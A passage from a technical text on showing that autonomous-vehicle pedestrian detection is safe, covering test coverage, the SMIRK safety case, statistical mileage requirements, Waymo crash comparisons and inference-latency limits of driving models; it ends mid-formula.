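Completeness is the hardest of these properties to show because nobody can enumerate every conceivable driving situation, as *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) points out. A team can at least list conditions that describe a street scene, such as light, rain, clothing and walking direction. But ten conditions with five possible values each give 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. At 30 seconds each, a single simulator would need more than nine years to run them all once.

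Pairwise testing is a common shortcut. The team requires only that every value of each condition occurs at least once with every value of each other condition. Ten conditions with five values each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, so there are 1,125 value pairs to cover. One scenario covers 45 of them, so the team needs at least 25 scenarios. In practice, a few dozen are enough.

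The shortcut makes sense because many failures need only two conditions, such as a dark coat and a dark street. *WM-Cov* (2026), a method for judging simulated driving tests, includes pairs for this reason and combines them with single values in one score:

coverage = α Σ wᵢcᵢ + (1 − α)p

For each feature i of the scenarios, cᵢ is the share of its possible values that the tests include, and wᵢ is its weight. The share of covered pairs is p, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much single values count relative to pairs. A set of tests can score high and still have a serious gap. For example, it might cover 98% of pairs but lack the one that combines a child with dusk.

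Pairwise coverage also leaves out most combinations of three. The ten conditions have 15,000 of these (120 triples of conditions, each with 125 combinations of values), and 40 scenarios can include at most 4,800. If a network fails only when a pedestrian carries an umbrella, at dusk, on a wet road, the tests will probably miss the problem, and they will certainly miss it if nobody put umbrellas on the list. Even if a test includes the right combination, one successful run is weak evidence of a low failure rate, since a network that fails in one such scene out of ten will usually pass.

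Researchers have not agreed on how much coverage is enough. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites the criticism that combinatorial testing and similar methods lack a systematic way to determine this. Driving around does not solve the problem, because some road layouts are also rare. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes randomly chosen routes as unlikely to cover roundabouts sufficiently.

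### SMIRK, a safety case from 2022

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) works through these problems for SMIRK, a deliberately simple pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs only in a simulator. The Swedish group published everything, including the data. SMIRK's radar detects objects ahead, and a small network then checks whether the camera image shows a pedestrian. The ODD is very simple, a rural lane in clear daylight with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

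SMIRK's main requirement was to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian was imminent. The team split this into two requirements. SMIRK had to identify the pedestrian whenever the radar predicted a collision within four seconds, and it had to reject objects unlike its training data, such as cones. The team then set numerical limits. SMIRK could miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, and it could make at most one false detection per 1,000 images within 80 metres.

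The team derived 20 data requirements from these, grouped them under relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy, and linked them in a table to the requirements they served. For example, SMIRK had to recognise pedestrians whatever their size or pose in the image, so the data had to show them from every angle and at distances from 10 to 100 metres. The box marking each pedestrian could be at most 10% larger than necessary.

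The simulator supplied eight human figures. Each walked or ran through 616 scripted scenes, and simple shapes such as cones and cubes crossed the road in another 100. The team could have matched the share of men in Sweden's population (39%) or among pedestrians killed there (57%), but chose 50%. To keep the test independent, the team used each figure in only one data set. The network trained on three adults. A woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker appeared only in the final test, which engineers outside the development team ran.

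In that test, the network alone missed 0.18% of pedestrians at close range but made too many false detections. Adding an anomaly detector, a second network that rejects unfamiliar images, brought false detections below the limit but raised the miss rate to 3.2%, still well under 7%. The results by subgroup, measured at all distances, were less consistent.

| Subgroup in the final test | Detected by the network alone | Detected with the anomaly detector |
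|---|---|---|
| Woman | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Construction worker | 99.9% | 96.2% |
| Child | 93.9% | 93.6% |
| Anyone partly outside the image | 84.0% | 78.1% |

Most of the misses of the child occurred beyond 80 metres, outside the range that the requirements covered. The misses of the construction worker are more worrying. The anomaly detector caused 2,762 additional misses, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them were of the worker. Each figure appeared in roughly 30,000 images at that range, so SMIRK missed the worker in more than 8% of his images. It met the 7% limit only because the team applied the limit to all three figures together. Borg and colleagues list the subgroup as "male pedestrians", which makes the problem easy to overlook.

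The team then tested the complete system in 25 pedestrian scenarios, selected from 2,430 combinations by pairwise testing. SMIRK braked in all of them and avoided a collision in 23. But 25 scenarios cannot cover every pair of values, because six pedestrian figures and five walking directions alone make 30 pairs. Only one scenario had a pedestrian moving straight towards the car. The pedestrian started running 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and the car hit them at almost full speed.

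The researchers acknowledge other limits. They did not analyse how the safety case would carry over to a real car. Objects appear in the simulated world only if a script puts them there, so the training data had very little variety in objects other than pedestrians. All the human figures had the same radar signature, and the anomaly detector was too unreliable to use within 10 metres. The simulator's catalogue contained no girls or female road workers.

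SMIRK predates ISO/PAS 8800, so its makers combined a draft of the SOTIF standard with AMLAS, a University of York method for building safety cases for machine learning. Four years later, Bennaceur and colleagues also studied pedestrian braking in a simulator, but used failures to find gaps in the requirements. An evolutionary search tried combinations of pedestrian size, clothing, crossing direction and weather to find cases where the car failed to brake properly. It found failures with children, with people crossing from left to right and in bad weather. For each kind of failure, engineers can change the data or the model, rewrite the requirement, or narrow the ODD. Failures in extreme fog, for example, meant that the ODD was too loosely defined. The search explores only conditions that someone has described, and Bennaceur and colleagues do not claim that it finds every failure.

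### What an average error hides

Companies with large fleets can also rely on sheer volume. The 447,000 hours of driving in Waymo's scaling study cover 5.6 million miles, all driven by humans. Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 models, with between 900,000 and 118 million weights, and related the prediction loss L, a measure of how badly a model predicts what road users do next, to the computation C that went into training:

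L(C) = aCᵇ + L∞

The exponent b is negative, so the loss falls as computation grows, but it never drops below L∞. The formula fitted much better with this floor than without it. The researchers do not know whether the floor comes from the unpredictability of people or from the limits of their data and the model's inputs.

Using more computation for training also reduced the distance between predicted and recorded paths, an open-loop measure, and the number of failures in 30-second closed-loop simulations. The researchers fitted similar curves to both, but caution that their range of computation was too narrow to establish a power law for either. A run counted as a failure if the car caused a collision, or if it got much further or much less far along its route than the human driver had. The number of failures could therefore fall because the car hesitated less at junctions, even if the number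 of collisions stayed the same.

An average error mostly reflects common situations, and the most common one in Waymo's data is driving straight ahead. The average error in NVIDIA's study is 0.91 metres. If one scene in 10,000 contained a pedestrian under an umbrella, and the model's error in those scenes were 10 metres, they would add only 0.001 metres to the average. If the error in those scenes then doubled while the error everywhere else fell by 1%, the average would still improve by about 0.008 metres.

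Naumann and colleagues found a milder case. When they added two side cameras to a model trained on 512 hours of driving, its average error hardly changed, because lane keeping dominated the data, but its error in turns and lane changes fell by 4–5%. A team that looked only at the average might have left the cameras out to save money.

To show that a network copes with a rare hazard, a team needs a separate test for that hazard, with enough examples to measure a failure rate. The team can collect those examples only for hazards it has thought of.

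### Making rare events and searching for them

Simulation can supply scenes that are too rare or dangerous to record. Adver-City, one of the data sets that Abbaspour and colleagues describe, recreates dangerous road layouts from accident reports and adds glare and heavy fog. Developers also use generative models to produce video of rare events. In a conventional simulator, the labels are exact, and engineers can change one condition at a time.

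But a simulated street has only the variety that its makers gave it, as the absence of girls from SMIRK's data illustrates. A generative model trained on recorded driving may also render ordinary pedestrians well and wheelchair users badly, because the recordings contain few wheelchair users, which is also why detectors struggle with them. If a team both trains and tests on synthetic images, the network can learn quirks of the rendering and still pass. Testing on real images of the same hazard, kept out of training, would guard against this, but the team turned to simulation because such images are scarce.

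The alternative is to mine recorded driving for rare events. This yields real scenes but few of them, as the search of Waymo's logs showed. Cars also record how other road users drive, which provides more examples. Baniodeh and colleagues estimate that ten miles of other road users' driving were as useful for training as two to three miles of the car's own, although the same cars recorded both.

Mined scenes can help a great deal, depending on how the model trains on them. In AutoVLA's failure-driven retraining, pedestrian collisions became less common after closed-loop training but more common after open-loop training.

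Mining introduces its own biases. Software that searches for unusual pedestrians can flag only those it detects. If it misses a person under an umbrella, that scene is left out of the training set unless something else flags it, such as the driver braking hard.

Mining also makes rare events look more common than they are. Suppose a pedestrian steps out in one of every 10,000 scenes on the road, but in one of every ten in the enriched training set. The odds are then 1 to 9 in training and 1 to 9,999 on the road, so the training odds are about 1,100 times higher. If the network learns from this set to rate certain blurred shapes as 90% likely to be a pedestrian, fewer than 1% of those shapes would be pedestrians on the road. A car that relied on the 90% figure would brake for shadows and risk being hit from behind. Engineers can correct the odds if they know how often the event happens on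 the road, but that frequency is uncertain for rare events. A careful team therefore keeps two test sets, one rich in rare hazards to measure misses and one that mirrors ordinary traffic to measure unnecessary braking.

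## How much driving it takes to show that a system is safe

Showing that a car copes with a hazard takes enough examples to measure how often it fails, and a short calculation gives the minimum. Suppose the car fails in any one encounter with probability p, and the encounters are independent, so the outcome of one has no effect on the next. The probability of n encounters without a failure is then

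(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean record would happen only 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, engineers can be 95% confident that the car fails in fewer than one in 100 encounters if it has completed 300 without a failure.

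The earlier example of an acceptance criterion allowed one failure to brake in 10,000 encounters with pedestrians. To show that a car meets this criterion, engineers need 30,000 encounters without a failure. If a pedestrian steps out once every 10,000 kilometres, the car has to drive 300 million kilometres to have that many encounters.

The rule also works for rates per hour. A rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour, the ISO 26262 limit for dangerous hardware failures, would take about 300 million hours of driving without a failure to show. A thousand cars running day and night would need 34 years. Hardware engineers avoid this by adding up the known failure rates of components, but a trained network has no parts whose failure rates could be added up this way.

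*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applies the same reasoning to road deaths. In 2013, 1.09 people died on US roads for every 100 million miles driven. A driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving non-stop at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

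The required distance grows with each failure. The 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7 after one failure and 6.3 after two, so a fleet with one death would need about 435 million miles. Showing that a fleet is better than human drivers takes even more driving if the difference is small. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet with a death rate 20% below that of human drivers would need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the improvement. For reported injuries, which are about 70 times as common as deaths, the equivalent distance is 161 million miles.

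### Why errors per image are not a hazard rate

A developer can run a pedestrian detector on millions of images in a day, but encounters are a better measure of testing than images, because images of the same pedestrian are not independent trials. The SMIRK emergency-braking test, for example, used roughly 30,000 close-range images of each human figure but only three figures. Even a perfect score on those images would be weak evidence that the detector would recognize a fourth person.

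In the earlier example, a pedestrian appears 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, which leaves a little under 0.6 seconds to get the brakes fully on. If computation and the brakes use up half of this time and the camera takes ten images a second, the detector gets about three images. The car stops in time if the detector finds the pedestrian in at least one of them. On average, the detector misses a pedestrian in 1% of images.

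If the misses are independent, the chance of three in a row is 0.01³, or one in a million. They are not independent if one pedestrian in 200 carries an umbrella that makes the detector miss them in every image, while it misses everyone else in about 0.5% of images. In that case the average is still 1%, but the car fails in about one encounter in 200. A miss rate of 1% per image is therefore consistent with a car that is 100 times better than the limit of one failure in 10,000 encounters, and with one that is 50 times worse.

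Driving software also uses a tracker to link detections over time. Once the tracker has followed a pedestrian for a second, it can predict where they are when the detector misses them in an image. It can't do this for someone the detector has never found. If the tracker waits for several detections before accepting a new object, it also delays braking for someone who appears suddenly.

The rate of false detections is just as hard to convert. SMIRK's developers set a limit of one in 1,000 images, which would be 36 an hour at ten images a second. Most of them would cause no braking if the tracker discarded objects that appeared in only one image, but a shadow that looked like a person for half a second could stop the car.

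Many missed detections do no harm, so engineers have to measure how often the complete braking system fails per encounter, not per image. Multiplying that rate by the number of encounters per hour gives the hazard rate.

### The record of driverless fleets

The fleet of a hundred cars that Kalra and Paddock assumed was larger than any that existed in 2016. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same places.

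| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |

The intervals are calculated from the number of Waymo's crashes and assume that the human rate is exactly right. The top row has the widest interval because it is based on very few crashes. Waymo's figures imply three crashes with a serious injury or a death, where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo counts seven crashes that injured a pedestrian, compared with an expected 93 for human drivers.

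Waymo takes its crash data from the reports that US regulators require from every company running automated driving systems. The crash rates for human drivers come from police records and traffic counts in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways, and Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It counts the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves, because the average crash involves 1.8 vehicles and counting crashes would make human drivers look nearly twice as safe. It also counts every crash in which its car made contact, whoever was at fault.

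People don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes are missing from the records and raises the benchmark to match. Without this correction, its estimated reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. It doesn't correct the benchmarks for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably favours the human drivers.

### Independent checks and disputes

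*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, January 2026) argued that robotaxis' safety advantage was unproven and that there were better ways to prevent fatal crashes anyway. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replied that Waymo's rate of serious injuries was about a tenth of human drivers' rate. One interviewee in the reply accepted that the analysis would be more credible if someone other than Waymo did it, but said nobody else had, although the data were available.

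The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, published such an analysis in July, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers read the companies' accounts of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and kept the 159 that they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars.

Over about 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas, a ratio of 0.32 (95% interval 0.25 to 0.40). For crashes with nonfatal injuries, the ratio was 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32). For crashes with pedestrians it was 0.24, but this was based on a single Waymo crash. The interval ran from 0.03 to 1.69, so on that evidence alone Waymo's rate of pedestrian crashes could be higher than that of human drivers.

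The method depends on the companies' own accounts of the crashes. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to apply a similar test to the same federal reports. Of 512 crashes for which the form named a police agency, the model classified 240 as not reportable, nearly always because the written account didn't mention the police. Teoh and colleagues did a similar check and found signs of police involvement in 16% of the crashes they had left out, but in only 68% of those they had judged clearly reportable. If these shares hold for Waymo's driverless crashes, the rate of crashes with police involvement is about 1.65 per million miles, still some 60% below the human rate.

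Waymo and the IIHS disagree more about how often human drivers crash than about how often Waymo's cars do. For San Francisco, Waymo's human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues uses 1.27. Waymo adds unreported crashes and weights the figure towards the dense districts where it operates, whereas the IIHS uses the average for the whole urban area. Waymo's weighting is sensible, but much of the 90% reduction it reports in the city depends on its choice of benchmark. A deliberately harsh comparison uses Waymo's rate for all five areas, 0.67, which includes every alleged injury, and the average human rate in the IIHS study, 1.49, which includes only injuries in police records. Waymo's rate is still 55% lower.

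Robotaxis also drive around empty, with nobody inside to injure. The car was empty in 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes that the IIHS counted. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the difference between driverless and human-driven cars in the share of crashes that injure someone. Waymo replies, persuasively, that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes with airbag deployments are down by the same 82% as injury crashes. Jang's figures also suggest that if Waymo's empty cars had injured people as often as its occupied ones, the company's injury rate would rise by roughly half but remain about 70% below its own benchmark.

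The average human crash rate includes crashes by people who drive drunk or look at their phones, so a self-driving car could beat it and still crash more often than a sober, attentive driver. Waymo points out that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive drivers cover, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. The nearest substitute is a study of insurance claims covering 25 million miles, which compared Waymo with people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo had 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for injury, but the comparison group may still include drunk or distracted drivers.

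A report from Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans reached the opposite conclusion, putting Waymo's rate of crashes with a death or serious injury at 1.5 times that of New York's ride-hail drivers. The newsletter Changing Lanes objects that a single crash provides a third of the evidence. If the evidence is three crashes, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.3 to 4.4. Waymo's own figure of 95% also rests on three serious crashes, but that gap is too large to be due to chance.

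All of this evidence concerns Waymo. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that US companies must report crashes but not mileage, and that Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate how often other companies' cars crash per mile.

### What the mileage can show about deaths

In a New York Times opinion piece, Jonathan Slotkin compared Waymo's results to a clinical trial that researchers stop early because the treatment plainly works. CleanTechnica's *Why Autonomous Vehicles Need Billions of Miles* (2025) disagreed. Slotkin's comparison is fair for injuries, where the difference is large and there are many crashes, but less so for deaths, which are much rarer.

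Waymo counts deaths as serious injuries rather than separately, because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result on deaths alone. In the IIHS data, human drivers had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This rate is higher than the RAND figure partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash. At that rate, human drivers would have had about six involvements in 271 million miles, and Waymo's record would be significantly better only if it had one or none. If Waymo's true rate is 80% below the human one, about 290 million miles would give it a better than 80% chance of showing that its rate is lower, but measuring how much lower would take far more miles.

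With so few events, a single crash can change the result. In August 2026 a man died in Dallas after a car hit him and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to the police account in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026). A comparison that covered Dallas and ignored fault would count this crash.

Waymo's growth should make it possible to judge, much sooner than experts expected, whether it is as safe as a human driver. When Waymo provided about 50,000 paid rides a week, Koopman estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that it would need perhaps 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than an average US driver. It has since driven more than 200 million miles in 18 months.

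Minor crashes provide evidence sooner than deaths because they are more common, as *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explained when the company had only 6.1 million test miles to analyse. But researchers can't simply use the human ratio of deaths to minor crashes to estimate deaths, because a fleet with a different mix of crashes may have a different ratio. Jang found that the share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path was only 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, and the share involving a single vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large.

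### Simulated encounters

Most kilometres of driving contain no dangerous encounter, and a simulator can skip those kilometres. A car would have to drive about 300 million kilometres to have 30,000 dangerous encounters, while one simulator could run that many in 250 hours, at 30 seconds each. Kalra and Paddock recommended supplementing road testing with simulation and scenario tests for this reason.

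Engineers can also simulate dangerous cases far more often than they occur, then weight the results by their real frequency:

P(failure) = Σ fᵢpᵢ

Here fᵢ is the share of real encounters that belong to type i, and pᵢ is the car's failure rate in that type. Suppose one encounter in 1,000 involves an umbrella at dusk. A random sample of 30,000 encounters would include about 30 of these, and by the rule of three, 30 successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 10%. If the car passes 3,000 simulated encounters of this type, the bound falls to one in 1,000, and umbrellas at dusk add at most one failure per million encounters to the total. Engineers still have to measure fᵢ in real traffic, because if umbrellas at dusk are ten times as common as assumed, they will cause ten times as many failures.

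Simulation can also provide evidence about deaths. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. However, this method cannot reveal new kinds of crash that only the software would cause, because it tests only crashes that humans had.

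The results also depend on how closely the simulator resembles the road. If it cannot reproduce the glare of low sun on a dirty lens, a billion simulated encounters will contain no failure from glare. Engineers therefore have to validate the simulator itself, for example by staging the same encounters on a test track and comparing the outcomes. For a given set of encounters,

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + rate at which the simulator wrongly predicts success

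The rule of three applies to the last term as well. If 300 staged encounters all end as the simulator predicted, the simulator could still wrongly predict success in up to 1% of encounters. That limit is 100 times the permitted failure rate of one in 10,000, and running more simulated encounters does not lower it. Lowering it to one in 10,000 by this method would take 30,000 staged encounters, which would remove much of the saving.

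Engineers can get stronger evidence from the same number of tests by comparing measurements instead of only counting successes and failures. If simulated and real stopping distances agree to within ten centimetres across a few hundred tests, and the car normally stops two metres short of the pedestrian, the evidence is much stronger than a count of successes alone. Engineers can also validate the simulated brakes, sensors and road users separately. This works well for brakes, which follow known physics, and less well for camera images and pedestrians. The new UN regulation on automated driving makes credible testing a legal duty, so manufacturers will have to defend their choice of validation methods to an authority.

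### The same car on the same roads

All these calculations treat past and future driving as trials of the same system under the same conditions. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion of the RAND report, Jones (2025) quotes Lorenzo Strigini's description of this assumption as "invariance in a system and the way it is used". In the same discussion, Koopman (2025) objected that any software update or change in the surroundings could invalidate earlier experience.

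Waymo pools the miles of all its software versions because, it says, smaller groups would contain too few crashes to analyse. It notes that safety researchers routinely do the same with emergency braking systems from different manufacturers. Pooling is a reasonable way to measure what the fleet has done so far, but the pooled miles are weaker evidence about the version now on the road. Waymo uses a separate safety review to decide whether to release a new version.

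Road conditions change as a fleet expands. Waymo's 271 million miles come from cities without appreciable snowfall, and its comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways. In July 2026 Waymo announced that it would soon drive in Denver, where it snows every winter, without a human specialist. The human benchmark also changes. US deaths per 100 million miles fell from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a fleet that only matched the 1994 rate would have had nearly 60% more deaths per mile than human drivers did in 2013.

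## Deadlines, model size and predictable timing

A detector that finds every pedestrian in a test is still useless in a car if it takes a second to find each one. In the running example, a car at 50 km/h has 8 metres, or about 570 milliseconds (ms), to get its brakes fully on after a pedestrian appears 20 metres ahead. Every 100 ms of delay uses up 1.4 of those 8 metres.

That time has to cover everything from light reaching the camera to the brakes reaching full pressure. For a camera that takes 15 images a second, the budget might look like this:

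| Step | Time | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the next image | up to 67 ms | 0.9 m |
| Exposure, readout and transfer to the computer | 30 ms | 0.4 m |
| Perception and planning | about 250 ms | 3.5 m |
| Control software and message to the brakes | 20 ms | 0.3 m |
| Build-up of brake pressure | 200 ms | 2.8 m |

The fixed times are round numbers for illustration, except for the camera's 67 ms, and perception and planning get the remaining time. The budget also leaves out the slight braking while the pressure builds.

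The first row assumes that the computer is free when the image arrives. A model that takes 151 ms per image can use only every third image from this camera, or one every 200 ms. If a pedestrian appears just after one of those images, the car waits up to 200 ms for the next and another 151 ms for the result. The camera, control software and brakes add 250 ms, for a total of up to 601 ms, which is about 30 ms too late. With the average wait of 100 ms, the car would stop in time.

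The car travels 10 metres while a model that takes 717 ms completes a single run. If the pedestrian appeared just after the model received an image, the car would reach them before the model produced any output that included them.

Driving more slowly gives a car more time, as does keeping a longer distance from the vehicle ahead. At 30 km/h it needs 4.3 metres to stop instead of 12, which leaves almost 1.9 seconds before it must brake for the same pedestrian. The speed limit in the operational design domain (ODD) therefore determines how large a model the car can run in time.

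### Late answers and stale answers

Engineers call a deadline hard if a late answer counts as a failure, and soft if lateness only makes the answer less useful. A voice assistant has a soft deadline. Engineers usually treat the deadline for emergency braking as hard, although impact speed rises continuously with the delay. If the brakes come on 50 ms too late, the car hits the pedestrian at about 12 km/h, and at 100 ms too late, about 17 km/h. The first few milliseconds of delay add the most impact speed because a braking car loses more speed per metre as it slows.

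A detection can also be correct for the image but out of date by the time it is ready. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres per second moves 0.2 metres in 151 ms but 1.1 metres in 717 ms, which is enough to step from the kerb into the car's path. Ordinary tests don't measure this error because they compare each detection with the image it came from, however long the detection took.

*Towards Streaming Perception* (Li, Wang and Ramanan, 2020) introduced a test that continuously compares a detector's most recent output with where the objects are at that moment. Slow, accurate detectors did badly because the objects had moved by the time the results were ready, and detectors of middling speed and accuracy scored best. Forecasting where each object would be when the output was ready recovered some of the loss. A detector also sometimes did better by waiting for the next image, because if it starts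 at once on an old one, it may still be busy when the new one arrives.

Forecasting works well for someone who walks steadily, less well for someone who stops or turns, and not at all for someone who has been detected only once, because their velocity is still unknown.

### Measuring the slowest runs

One slow run can be enough to cause a crash, so engineers also measure tail latency, the latency that only a small, specified share of runs exceeds. *MLPerf Automotive* (Shojaei, Djurdjevic et al., 2025) describes a public benchmark that uses this measure to compare computers for cars. Chip makers and car suppliers developed the benchmark through the industry group MLCommons, and some carmakers have begun to ask for its results when they choose hardware.

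For the driving tasks, the benchmark reports the 99.9th-percentile latency, which one run in 1,000 exceeds. The reference results come from a V100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU). GPUs do thousands of calculations in parallel and run most large neural networks.

| Model | Task | Input per run | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer-tiny | Locating objects in three dimensions | Six small images | 100 ms |
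| SSD | Finding objects in an image | One 8-megapixel image | 592 ms |
| UniAD | End-to-end driving | Six small images | 614 ms |
| DeepLabv3+ | Assigning every pixel to a class | One 8-megapixel image | 1,728 ms |

SSD and DeepLabv3+ are older and smaller than many current models, but they are slow here because the images are large, which matters for detecting small or distant objects. They run much faster on a newer GPU, the H100, where Shojaei and colleagues measured about 105 ms for SSD and 150 ms for DeepLabv3+. However, neither GPU is made for cars, and suppliers normally optimise the reference programs for their own hardware before they submit results.

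Chips for cars perform from about five trillion to a thousand trillion operations per second and draw tens to hundreds of watts. A passenger car lasts 9 to 23 years, depending on the country. Unless the maker replaces the computer, every later version of the driving model has to meet its deadlines on the chip the car was sold with.

The benchmark's designers chose 99.9% as a compromise, because a stricter percentile needs more runs and a valid test already takes about a day. This limit is still loose for braking. At 15 images a second, one late result in 1,000 means one about every 67 seconds. If stopping for a pedestrian depended on a single image, lateness alone would cause a failure in one encounter in 1,000, ten times the limit of one in 10,000 in the earlier example. Having several usable images lowers the risk, but late results tend to cluster, since whatever slows one run often slows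 the next. The percentile also sets no limit on how late the slowest runs may be.

### What a large model costs

Models that reason in words take longer still. Alpamayo 1.5, a vision-language-action (VLA) model from NVIDIA with ten billion weights, needs 717 ms per run on an RTX PRO 6000, a powerful workstation GPU. *FlashDrive* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) cuts this to 151 ms by removing a different kind of wasted work from each of the model's four stages.

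| Stage | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding the camera images | 87 ms | 12 ms |
| Reading images and text into the language model | 165 ms | 47 ms |
| Writing the reasoning | 272 ms | 45 ms |
| Computing the trajectory | 193 ms | 47 ms |
| Total | 717 ms | 151 ms |

Part of the gain came from sending commands to the GPU more efficiently. The general-purpose processor (CPU) normally sends the GPU hundreds of small commands per run, and the GPU is often idle between them. Merging some of these commands, and recording them once to replay as a block, reduced the total to 513 ms without changing what the model computes.

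The model takes as input the last four images from each of four cameras. Three of each camera's four images were already part of the previous run, so the faster version encodes only the newest image and reuses stored results for the others. It also reuses stored results in the second stage, where the language model processes thousands of tokens (small pieces of text or image). The stored results are slightly wrong because the model computed them before the newest image existed. Reusing them raised the average trajectory error from 1.72 to 2.04 metres, and retraining the part that computes the trajectory reduced it to 1.73.

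A language model normally writes one token at a time, and Alpamayo's reasoning is about 16 tokens long. In FlashDrive, a much smaller model proposes eight tokens at once. The large model checks them all in one pass and accepts 5.6 on average. This works because reasoning about driving follows a fairly fixed template.

The last stage refines random noise into a trajectory in eight steps. The direction of change varies a lot in the early and late steps but hardly at all in the middle ones, so the faster version reuses an earlier result in four of the eight steps.

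The accelerated model drove about as well as the original. Its single predicted trajectory was slightly closer to the recorded one (1.57 metres off versus 1.71), but the best of its six candidates was slightly further away (0.84 metres versus 0.77). In closed-loop simulation the collision rate fell from 0.19 to 0.15, and the car left the road less often but was in the wrong lane more often. Li and colleagues conclude that the acceleration does not compromise safety. But the simulation covered only 100 short scenes, so a difference of this size could easily be due to chance, and a rare new failure would probably not have appeared.

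### On hardware closer to a car's

A workstation GPU draws more power than most cars can spare. The closest hardware to a vehicle chip in the FlashDrive tests was Jetson Thor, a computer module for robots and other machines. On it, Alpamayo 1.5 took 3.77 seconds per run, and the accelerated version took 0.944 seconds. A planner may need several candidate trajectories to choose from, and with six, the times rose to 14.6 and 1.5 seconds.

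The car covers 13 metres in 944 ms. Even if the model started on an image taken at the instant the pedestrian appeared, the car in the example would hit them at about 42 km/h. At 30 km/h the accelerated model would usually be fast enough, but not if the pedestrian appeared just after a run had started.

A driving model also has to share its computer with other software. *Efficient Block-Layer Parallel Inference for Vision-Language-Action on Hybrid Architectures* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of two VLA models in a vehicle that was also running Autoware, an open-source driving system, with Autoware's planner switched off. The vehicle's server-class GPU had 48 gigabytes of memory. One model, Orion, needed about 45 gigabytes and Autoware needed 7.8, so Orion could not run. The other, MindDrive, fitted, but its latency rose from 443 ms on the bench to 546 ms in the vehicle.

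The team then moved the last layers of each model from the GPU to the CPU, so that the GPU can start on the next image while the CPU finishes the current one. Orion now fitted into memory, and MindDrive in the vehicle produced a new plan every 390 ms. The paper calls this interval the latency, but each image still has to pass through both processors, which takes longer. On the bench, MindDrive's GPU part took 306 ms and its CPU part 301 ms, so each plan was based on an image about 607 ms old, compared with 443 ms before the change. More frequent plans make driving smoother, but the car can take longer than before to react to a pedestrian who has just stepped out.

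### Reasoning less often, or less

Another way to save time is to skip the reasoning on most runs. AutoMoT (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a large part that interprets the scene and a smaller part that chooses the trajectory. A step takes 117 ms if both parts run on every image, but 37 ms if the smaller part reuses the larger part's stored results. In a test on recorded driving, using results that were a second old increased the average trajectory error only from 0.322 to 0.324 metres.

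This is encouraging for ordinary traffic, which changes little in a second. It is weaker evidence for emergencies, because they have little effect on the average and the recorded scenes did not react to the car. A pedestrian who stepped out half a second ago is missing from the stored results. The smaller part receives the current camera and lidar data, but it has to recognise the pedestrian without up-to-date results from the larger part. The 37 ms also excludes refreshing the stored results, which takes 80 ms each time and may compete for the same GPU.

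SlackDrive, by Pei, Zhou and colleagues (2026), instead adjusts the amount of computation before every run. It can give the driving model more or fewer image tokens, and each setting b has a known driving score and a known running time L₀(b) on an otherwise idle computer. From the latest runs, SlackDrive estimates how much slower than normal the computer currently is (μ) and how much this varies (σ). It then picks the best-scoring setting that satisfies

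L₀(b) × (μ + κσ) ≤ τ

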